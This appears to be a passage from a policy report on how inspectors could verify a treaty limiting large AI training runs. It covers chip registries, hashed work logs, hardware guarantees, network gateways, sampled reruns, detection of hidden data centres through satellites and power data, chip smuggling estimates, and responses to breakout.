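Inspectors visiting a declared site with 100,000 H100s at the end of a 30-day month would start by counting the chips. They would open a random selection of servers and compare the serial numbers with a list from the operator. Seals and cameras would show whether anyone had moved chips since the last visit. Baker and colleagues also propose copying the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design during construction, so that nobody can add a hidden room. The chips would supply 72 million chip-hours in the month, and the rest of the inspection would check how those hours were used.

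All month, equipment at the site has been recording the work as hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The operator keeps the files and the inspectors keep the hashes, so the operator cannot change the files later without the inspectors being able to detect it. Meters have also recorded how much power the chips drew.

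The inspectors then choose some jobs at random. The operator sends the files for those jobs to a small, sealed group of computers, which checks them against the hashes, runs the jobs again and compares the results. The inspectors supply these computers and guard them against tampering, while the operator controls everything that leaves the room. Only a short answer comes out, such as "match" or "no match". The same computers can test whether a job obeyed the treaty, for example by counting its FLOP or running safety tests on the model.

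Finally, the inspectors work out whether the declared jobs account for all the computing time:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × share of peak speed achieved)

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a declared 10²⁶ FLOP of work would account for about 69.4 million of the 72 million chip-hours. The other 2.6 million may be repairs and idle time, but they would also be enough for 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of secret training. That gap could be acceptable under a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, which the secret training would exceed.

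| Step | What the inspectors see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Servers, serial numbers, seals | What the chips are computing |
| Record the work | Hashes and power readings | Code, data, weights, customers' questions |
| Check the record | Whether sampled jobs match | The contents of those jobs |
| Account for the time | Total chip-hours and the share explained | How the work was done |

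A rival still learns from this how large the site is and how busy it has been, so the method reduces the trade-off between transparency and security but does not remove it.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence, which they call layers. They think each layer could eventually cover all four tasks alone, and that several together would be much harder to evade.

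| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of the chip's own work | Inspectors may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Records of data moving between machines | The fastest links are very hard to tap |
| Sensors, combined with reruns | An outside estimate of how much the chips worked | The estimate is imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
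| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | A small, well-prepared team can lie |
| National intelligence | Evidence the operator did not supply | Other countries may be unable to check it |

The layers help because they fail for different reasons. A flaw in a chip could spoil its own records without affecting a power meter from another supplier. Rerunning a sample of the work can distinguish a permitted job from a forbidden one, which the meter cannot do. Bypassing any of this equipment would take skilled engineers, any of whom might reveal what they had done.

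OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each person on a project that size independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one person did. With a team of 30, the chance would be 26%. Baker and colleagues suggest having many employees visit the inspectors' office regularly, all for the same length of time, so that the employer cannot tell who reported anything.

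Automating AI research reduces the number of people who could report violations of a treaty limiting it. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and building maintenance staff. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to report violations, although a developer could skip or undo that training. Inspectors will therefore have to rely more on the technical layers of verification as automation advances.

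### Records from the chip itself

Two existing security features could help record what a chip does. Secure boot prevents the chip from starting with unapproved software. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and lets the chip sign a statement of which program it ran. Together they could produce a certificate for each job, confirming that particular code and data produced a particular model. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology nonprofit, to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets.

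Because the evidence comes from inside the chip, this layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But inspectors must trust a chip that the other side owns and may have designed. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Nvidia shipped roughly four million data-centre processors in 2023, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

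A chip could also count its own FLOP. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them weak evidence against a determined adversary because Nvidia built them to find faults. A more ambitious design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and only an authorised party can renew it. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects they would have to be bigger to include proper protection against physical attack.

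### A guard beside the chip

Engineers could avoid some of these problems by running the verification on a separate processor. In one version of a proposal called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a "guarantee processor" sits next to the AI accelerator inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All instructions and data going to or from the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, which can count FLOP without counting the same operation twice, keep hashes of the training data, and produce a signed statement that the accelerator did not do a certain kind of work. Opening the enclosure erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

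This separation makes the guard easier to trust. Its designers can publish the whole design for both countries to examine, which Nvidia would be unlikely to do with its best accelerator, and they can choose security over speed. Some versions would also fit existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one in less than two years. In April 2026 Ansari still classed FlexHEG as needing research and development, and found no published answer to how much it would slow the accelerator. Funding has been small for such a project, with $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

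Besides recording, some FlexHEG designs would block forbidden work or switch the chip off if nobody renewed its licence. That would make violations harder, but it would also give whoever controls the licences power over another country's economy. FlexHEG's proponents concede that governments would think fully automatic compliance checks violate their sovereignty. A device that only records is easier to accept, and a treaty could let governments decide how to respond to violations.

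The enclosure may also not need to be perfect. Ansari argues that a state with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection on a few chips but could not afford to do so on thousands. The enclosure would only need to show marks of tampering that inspectors could find later, as the IAEA's seals do. This argument does not cover a weakness that someone adds at the factory, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

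### A gateway at the edge of the site

Network taps copy data as it passes along a cable. Links between individual accelerators carry around a terabyte a second, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Links between servers are easier to tap, but they still carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. Inspectors would therefore have to keep samples or hashes instead of full copies.

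Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a tap where the data centre connects to the outside world. Their "Secure Gateway Device" works in four steps:

- All traffic entering or leaving the site passes through the gateway, which overwrites the parts of each data packet that are not content, such as connection numbers, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule. This removes places where someone could hide a message.
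- When the gateway needs random numbers for this, both sides supply one. Each side commits to its number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines them, so neither side controls the result.
- The gateway hashes the content and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A piece of glass splits the light in the fibre and gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
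- Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes. The operator must send the matching data to a sealed facility, which reruns the work.

The glass splitter is the most useful idea in the design because it lets each side use its own processor and check the other's. American and Chinese officials would struggle to agree on a processor that both trusted, since no known method can fully rule out a hidden weakness. An inspector could work out a short message by trying likely ones until one produced the right hash, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend protecting the operator by grouping at least ten tokens under each hash.

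Storing the operator's records would be affordable even with inefficient methods. A site with 100,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would need about 1.26 million terabytes of storage a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which is under 1% of the cost of such a site.

The gateway records what leaves the building but does not directly detect secret work inside it. It would catch an operator who trained a forbidden model and sent it to customers. It would be less effective against a forbidden model that stayed inside and worked on AI research, because a few pages of useful results are much smaller than a set of weights. Inspectors would still have to account for the chip-hours. Cankaya and colleagues are working on further taps inside the site.

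### Rerunning a sample

Inspectors can rerun a random sample of the jobs in the log instead of all of them. Suppose 1% of the jobs are false. The probability that a sample of 300 contains no false jobs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so inspectors who rerun 300 jobs have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A sample of 300 works about as well for a log of ten million jobs as for one of 100,000.

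Inspectors need more checks to detect smaller lies. If only 0.1% of the jobs are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that raising that chance to 96% takes 3,200 checks.

Jobs also differ in size. Inspectors who checked 300 jobs out of 100,000 would almost certainly miss a single false one, even if it had used a tenth of the site's computing. They can instead divide the log into slices of equal chip-hours and sample those. In the example, 1% of the month's chip-hours amounts to about 10²⁴ FLOP, so checking 300 slices would give a 95% chance of catching a false declaration as large as MIRI's limit.

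The computing needed for reruns depends on how much computing each slice took. If each takes 100 chip-hours to rerun, a sealed cluster of 100 chips can finish all 300 in twelve and a half days. But one minute of a training run that uses the whole site takes about 1,700 chip-hours, so rerunning 300 slices of that size would occupy 1,000 chips for about three weeks.

A successful rerun shows that the declared steps lead to the declared result. Researchers have proposed further tests to show that the operator actually trained the model that way. Inspectors would check that random numbers the operator could not choose determined the model's initial weights and the order of its training data. They would also check that each saved copy of the model shows the strongest memorisation of the data used just before it was saved. These tests have worked in a few small experiments. Random ordering does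 not suit reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data during training, so inspectors would need other tests for this growing part of AI training.

A more rigorous alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing it. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such proofs do not require anyone to trust the hardware, but the main obstacle is the amount of computing they need. Replaying saved copies takes less computing but gives only statistical assurance. For a treaty about very large training runs, a practical check with a 95% chance of detecting a violation is probably more useful than a proof that takes too much computing to produce.

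### Why honest reruns can disagree

Two runs of the same job can give slightly different answers even if nobody cheats, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI accelerator does many additions at once and may not finish them in the same order each time.

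These differences are usually tiny, but they can change which word a language model picks when two are almost equally likely. The model uses each word to choose the next, so the rest of the answer may also differ. Some models also process several customers' requests together in a way that lets one request affect the answer to another.

Inspectors can deal with this by allowing small differences or by eliminating them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method of the first kind for companies that pay someone else to train or run a model. An exact match between hashes shows that nobody has altered the stored data. The checker then recomputes a step and accepts the result if the relative error is below a threshold that depends on how precisely the chips store numbers.

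A threshold always leaves some room for hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the best published method would leave about 0.1 bits per token unexplained. In the worst case, with 200,000 accelerators at full output, this would add up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a trillion-byte model in under three days. This is by far the largest known leak in the gateway design.

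It is better to make the rerun match the original exactly. Operators can record the random numbers the model used, rerun whole groups of requests together, and use the same rounding rules. They can also calculate with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. Faulty hardware causes rare errors, but these usually disappear if inspectors run the job again. In April 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published software that makes a leading model's output reproducible, apparently with little loss of speed. If other developers can do the same, choosing the right software will remove a serious technical obstacle.

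### What the inspection takes for granted

A cheat would try to break one of the assumptions behind these checks:

- The list of chips is complete.
- The monitored cables are the only way for data to leave the site.
- The operator fixed its records before it knew which ones the inspectors would choose.
- The meters, taps and sealed computers work as both sides believe.
- The declared jobs used about as much computing time as the inspectors think.
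- The treaty's technical rule covers the danger that the treaty is meant to prevent.

The assumption about computing time is weak because accelerators run at anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of their peak speed, depending on the job. If the chips in the example ran at 44% while the inspectors assumed 40%, the operator would have enough time left over for another 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared computation. The inspectors could assume 50% to be safe, but an honest operator running at 40% would then seem to have 16 million chip-hours missing. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators run their chips more efficiently.

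Power readings reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it, because the energy a chip uses for each operation depends on settings that the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) also notes that a power meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared work ran. Inspectors therefore have to combine meter readings with reruns of the declared work.

The treaty's rule may be the hardest part to get right. Sealed computers can count FLOP easily, but a treaty on automated AI research would require someone to decide whether a job counts as dangerous research. Fixed tests reveal few secrets but may miss new methods. Human auditors can follow up anything suspicious, but they remember what they saw. IFP lists a third option, an AI inspector that examines the secret material, reports only whether there was a breach, and has its memory wiped. Both sides would have to trust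 that AI, which may be as difficult as trusting each other's chips.

### What exists and what is still a design

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and found that those most useful for a treaty were mostly the least mature.

| Tool | Rating | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Ready now | Long used for nuclear material, but cannot watch a site continuously |
| Power monitoring | Ready now for rough checks | No published rate of false alarms |
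| Software that recognises AI training | Ready now with cooperative operators | 95% accurate across ten model designs; untested against deception |
| Certificates from confidential computing | Needs research | On sale, but not yet for jobs that span many accelerators |
| FLOP counters that resist tampering | Needs research | No working prototype |
| FlexHEG | Needs research | Designs only |
| Proof of how a model was trained | Needs research | Early methods that nobody has proved secure |

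The gateway also exists mostly as a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical data-centre link. Other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at full speed, and stock exchanges use similar taps to record trades. A small demonstration would take a few engineers several months to build, and other people would still need to test it by trying to get round it.

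Features inside the chip will take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If chipmakers started now, the features would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If companies automate AI research by 2028, as some of their leaders expect, a treaty meant to slow it would have to rely on inspectors and on equipment that fits existing chips.

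IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this technology. It recommends a verifiable data centre, but first wants the US government and industry to build shared test clusters, which might cost tens of millions of dollars. It also proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements about their computers and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. This is a good use of money even if no treaty follows, because companies could use the same tools to check the promises they make to one another. The Pentagon's research agency set a precedent with Project Vela, which developed ways of monitoring the 1963 test ban.

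### Can access replace technology?

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often rely on physical access instead of waiting for better chips. Inspectors who can enter a building do not need a chip that reports its own location. If an operator briefly shows them its code, they can learn what power readings to expect from its normal work.

Inspectors could also restrict the cables between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, a group sends out about 8 megabits of text a second, so a 10-megabit-a-second link would be enough to serve customers. But if the groups were training a trillion-weight model together, they might have to exchange 16 trillion bits after each step, which would take more than 18 days over the same link.

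Better training methods make this limit less effective. Ansari cites research that cut the necessary communication a hundredfold, and companies have already trained models with up to ten billion weights over ordinary internet connections. But even with a hundredfold cut, each exchange in the example would take more than four hours. The limit would therefore gain time at modest cost, and inspectors could check it by looking at the cables.

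States may refuse inspections, as the Soviet Union refused seven visits a year to look for nuclear tests. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement, so they show only what governments could do if they wanted to.

IFP warns that without better verification technology, a reliable agreement might require large-scale inspections or even shutting data centres down, so "pacing" AI could in practice mean pausing it. A government that wants to keep its data centres running under a treaty therefore has a reason to accept some inspections or pay for less intrusive tools.

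Inspections could be easier to accept if governments kept military computing in separate buildings and admitted inspectors only to the sites that do large-scale training. Inspectors would then need to confirm that the closed buildings had too little computing power for such training, perhaps by counting the chips that go in. Inspectors could also come from a neutral agency. Operators might trust it more than a rival's officials, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence-gathering capabilities.

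## How could hidden data centres be found?

A state could admit inspectors to every declared site and still train a forbidden model elsewhere, much as Iraq hid nuclear work from the IAEA. To find such a project, other governments would have to look for its chips, its buildings, its electricity use or the people who run it.

### What a secret project would need

Suppose a state wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed.

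chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000

Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the site needs about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 American homes. A training run a tenth the size needs a tenth of the chips and power. A violator willing to train for two years can shrink the site almost as much.

| Training run | Finished in 90 days | Finished in two years |
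|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 4,000 chips, 5.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 400 chips, 0.55 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 chips, 0.45 MW | 40 chips, 0.06 MW |

A two-year training run would waste money today because competitors with newer chips and methods would overtake it. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that the longest run worth starting is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed the whole field, that limit would rise to about two years, which would make slow, inconspicuous cheating more worthwhile.

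Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, assess which ways of enforcing a treaty would still work if it banned smaller and smaller data centres. They think governments could track newly made chips and police known sites even under a low size limit, though the cost would rise as the limit fell. They expect the search for chips that are already hidden to fail first. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles.

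### Following chips from the factory

The registry in Belfield's plan would have to track each chip from the factory through every change of owner. This is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators need. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. If a factory refused monitoring, the treaty's members could halt its production.

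Chips sold before the registry opened are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its database of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. They expect researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for about 30 of the 90-day runs above. That figure is very rough. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its count of chips with "other" owners by about a million H100-equivalents.

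A million chips is about 5% of the world's stock. Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and at that pace the same chips would make up less than 1% of the stock in two years. Under a halt like the one MIRI proposes, they would remain a much larger share of the stock, and better algorithms would make it possible to train more capable models on them.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

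The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. An earlier estimate of 452,000 by the newsletter ChinaTalk is well within Epoch AI's range. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia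 in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

This uncertainty would be a serious problem for a treaty. If China declared all its chips except 5% of the smuggled ones, it would have about 33,000 undeclared chips, enough for the 90-day run. American officials could not detect the missing chips from sales records, because their estimate might be wrong by hundreds of thousands.

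Chips made in China leave no foreign sales records, but for now there are relatively few of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese producer, to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. Even so, if Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 10 million H100s in a year, 4% of that would be enough for a dozen secret runs. Foreign monitors would need access to Chinese chip and memory plants, preferably before Chinese memory production catches up.

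### Asking a chip where it is

A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the answer within four milliseconds of sending the question, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from another place.

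*Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, favours this "ping-based" method, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It expects the system to produce useful leads at an affordable cost, but says its shortcomings have received too little attention. Rahman notes that many older chips lack the firmware it needs, and that a cheat could combine them with newer chips in the same training run. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give hackers a new way in.

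American law does not yet require such checks. The Chip Security Act would require them for exported chips. Negotiators included it in the annual defence bill, whose text they released on 8 December 2026, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers of Congress still had to hold a final vote.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, such as pings or on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so smugglers might move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible, since nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for the same reason.

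The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. The bill would cover only chips that go abroad. China would learn nothing from it about chips inside the United States, so a treaty would need its own system.

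### Looking from above

Cooling equipment can reveal a data centre from above, but it becomes less distinctive as the site shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100s can still stand out, because the building needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space and a row of large cooling towers looks odd beside it. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, based on one open-source test in which software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones.

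| H100s at the site | Power | What satellites can see | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | At least 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Good, even if the owner tries to hide it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Good, unless the owner disguises it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very poor |

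The 45-megawatt site is well above the limit today, but Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. In three years, a cheat who could get the newest chips would need only 11 megawatts for the same run.

Infrared images show waste heat, but many factories give off heat too. Landsat 8, a public satellite, takes thermal images in which each pixel is 100 metres across, wider than the 10,000-chip building. Commercial satellites can take much sharper thermal images.

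A state could also hide its chips underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) calculates that the heat from 100,000 H100s at a depth of 35 metres would usually be indistinguishable from natural changes in sea temperature. Laying the cables would be much harder to hide, because only about 60 ships in the world can do it. Maintenance would also be difficult, since even on land, unexpected faults interrupted Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s about every three hours.

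Teague and colleagues therefore consider mines and ordinary industrial buildings more likely hiding places. A disguised factory can receive servers in normal deliveries, and technicians can come and go without attracting attention.

### Following the electricity

A disguised data centre still needs power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether American utilities could find even 16 H100s, MIRI's limit for an unmonitored site. With cooling, they would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 homes. They would also run day and night, while most businesses use far less power when they are closed. In a sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had such steady demand.

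Utilities have searched for hidden electricity use before. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at up to 4,000 sites, each drawing roughly as much as 16 H100s. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and used the differences to locate the thieves. It cut the thefts by more than 80%.

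Someone hiding chips could avoid attention by putting them in a business that already uses a lot of electricity. Larger sites could generate their own power, which Parshall does not examine. Getting utility data also requires the cooperation of the monitored country, so the data are much more useful for finding a data centre that a company is hiding from its own government than one that a government is hiding from a rival.

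### Training across many small sites

Distributed training lets developers train a model across several sites without fast links between them. Each site keeps a full copy of the model, trains it separately for a while, and then exchanges compressed updates with the others over the internet. Encryption hides what the updates contain.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, calculated what a cheat would need to train a model across sites that each held no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two sites and $1.6 million of hardware, one of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 34 sites and $31 million, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. The model would be only as good as one trained in a single data centre with about a fifth as much compute, partly because each copy must fit into a small site's memory.

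Parshall adjusted Rahman's simulator, assumed connections ten times as fast, and found that 131 to 298 sites could be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP. The large difference from Rahman's result shows how uncertain these estimates are. The largest published distributed run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Spreading chips out also gives inspectors more places to find. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide 16 H100s. The table shows how many of them inspectors would have to visit at random each year for a 95% chance of finding at least one secret installation within two years.

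| Secret run | Installations of 16 H100s | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

The American workplace-safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year, so even the largest of these programmes is imaginable. The estimates for these programmes hold only if inspectors always recognise an installation when they visit one. If the cheat hid small installations at some of the largest industrial sites, finding the 10²⁵ run would take about 40,000 inspections a year.

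Rahman also recommends limiting how much memory an unregistered site may have. Fifty older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times the memory, so a site that uses A100s can hold a larger model. Capping memory at that of 16 H100s would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ run by about half.

### Informants and spies

Every extra site adds potential whistleblowers. If three people at each of 131 sites each had an independent 1% chance of talking, the chance of at least one report would be 98%. Rewards could raise that chance. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer comparable rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman wants a similar programme for forbidden training runs.

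These programmes would be much less effective against a government. An engineer who exposed a secret state project could go to prison, and a government can choose a small, loyal team and put everyone in one building. A treaty could require each country to let its citizens report to an international agency, but other countries would struggle to protect those who did from punishment.

Intelligence agencies can look for large purchases and recruit informants abroad. Intercepted internet traffic is less useful because most of the data in a conventional training run never leave the building. Sensors placed nearby can pick up vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a whole country. Agencies may have better methods that outsiders do not know about.

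### What could stay hidden

Instead of building a secret site, a state could divert chips from a known civilian data centre, which would look the same in satellite images. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that a state could hide some chips in a secret room at a declared site or move them during an inspection. It could also switch a customer-service cluster to training, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a power meter on the site would catch most such attempts within a day.

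Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders would find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if the owners did not disguise them. They cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips by disguising them, though hiding one near the top of that range would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips.

The 32,000-chip project falls in the uncertain range, so a government might find it but should not count on it. It would probably miss a well-hidden site with 3,200 chips. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would be very hard to conceal because it would need about 320,000 chips and 450 megawatts, but spreading the same run over two years would reduce the number of chips to 40,000.

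Satellites could help enforce a limit on the very largest training runs, but not MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 40 chips could reach in two years. Enforcing a limit that low would depend mainly on knowing who has the chips. An accurate count on the day the treaty took effect would help more than better satellites, because once every existing chip was registered, inspectors would only have to keep track of new ones.

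## What happens if a state cheats or refuses to join?

Finding a hidden data centre helps only if other governments can act before the state using it gains the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. How long they have depends on the breakout time, which is how long a state needs to gain that capability after abandoning the agreement. The measure became well known through the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. American officials said the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

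### When three months is too short

An agreement can stop a cheat in time only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to work < breakout time

Suppose a state starts a secret 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 32,000 H100s. Foreign analysts need two months to find the site and confirm what it is. Governments then argue for a month about how to respond, and their response takes another month to stop the work. The response therefore takes effect after four months, a month after the state has finished its model. Agreeing on the response in advance would save a month, but the work would still stop only as the training run ended, so the analysts would also have to be faster.

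More chips and better methods both shorten the breakout.

| What the state has | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|
| 32,000 H100s | 90 days |
| 64,000 H100s | 45 days |
| 64,000 H100s and algorithms twice as efficient | About 22 days |
| The equivalent of 1.4 million H100s at a declared site | 2 days |

In the last case, the state openly expels the inspectors, takes over a data centre the size of Colossus 2 and finishes training its model two days later. A treaty therefore has to build delay into the declared sites. If only slow cables link small groups of chips to one another, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, the state must rewire the building before it can start training, and by then the expulsion will have alerted other states.

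Counting chips would not show inspectors that a state had improved its algorithms. If a state kept to every limit on chips for two years while its researchers secretly made their algorithms six times as efficient each year, it would need a thirty-sixth of the computation, and the 90-day run would take two and a half days. Other governments would not know how quickly the state could now break out. This is a serious argument for a treaty to cover research too, even though that would be intrusive.

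### Six ways to respond

| Response | Who could apply it | What would make the threat credible |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any party, through a standing commission | A deadline that leads automatically to the next step |
| Inspection on demand | Any party, or the treaty's inspectors | No veto for the accused state, and inspectors already in the country |
| Loss of chip supplies | Countries that make chips, memory and factory equipment | Every major supplier belongs to the treaty |
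| Sanctions | Large economies | Penalties that begin unless governments vote to stop them |
| Resumed development | The other AI powers | Chips, staff and plans ready for a restart |
| Force | States with cyber units or long-range weapons | A known target and a willingness to risk retaliation |

Consultation resolves honest mistakes, but it can be very slow. In 1983 the United States spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences forbade it. The Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989. The United States could tolerate a six-year dispute over one unfinished radar, but a 90-day training run would finish long before such a dispute was settled.

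Inspection on demand would be quicker if states used it, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention long avoided it, partly because demanding an inspection amounts to an accusation. If each side had a yearly quota of inspections that it was expected to use up, requests would be more routine. The treaty could also count a refusal as a violation, so that the accused state would gain nothing by stalling.

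Chip suppliers have unusual power because there are so few of them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. They propose that members refuse by default to export chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the control system. A cut-off would not affect chips the cheating state already has, so it could not stop the 90-day run, though it would make the next one harder. It would also be difficult to use against the United States, since Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all depend on American military protection.

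Sanctions have often stalled because a great power vetoed them, which is what Baruch wanted to prevent in 1946. Under the agreement with Iran, a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious violation, they would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Even automatic sanctions take months or years to hurt, and governments would hesitate to impose them on an economy as large as China's or America's.

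The other parties can restart their own development without anyone's permission, but their threat to do so may not be credible. In the trust dilemma, for example, racing carries a 15% risk of an uncontrolled system that would cost each state 20 units. If China races, the United States gets −2 by racing too and −3 by holding back, so China should expect it to race. But if a second racer raised the risk to 25%, the United States would get −4 by racing and would do better to hold back at −3. A government's threat to restart therefore becomes less credible the more it fears losing control.

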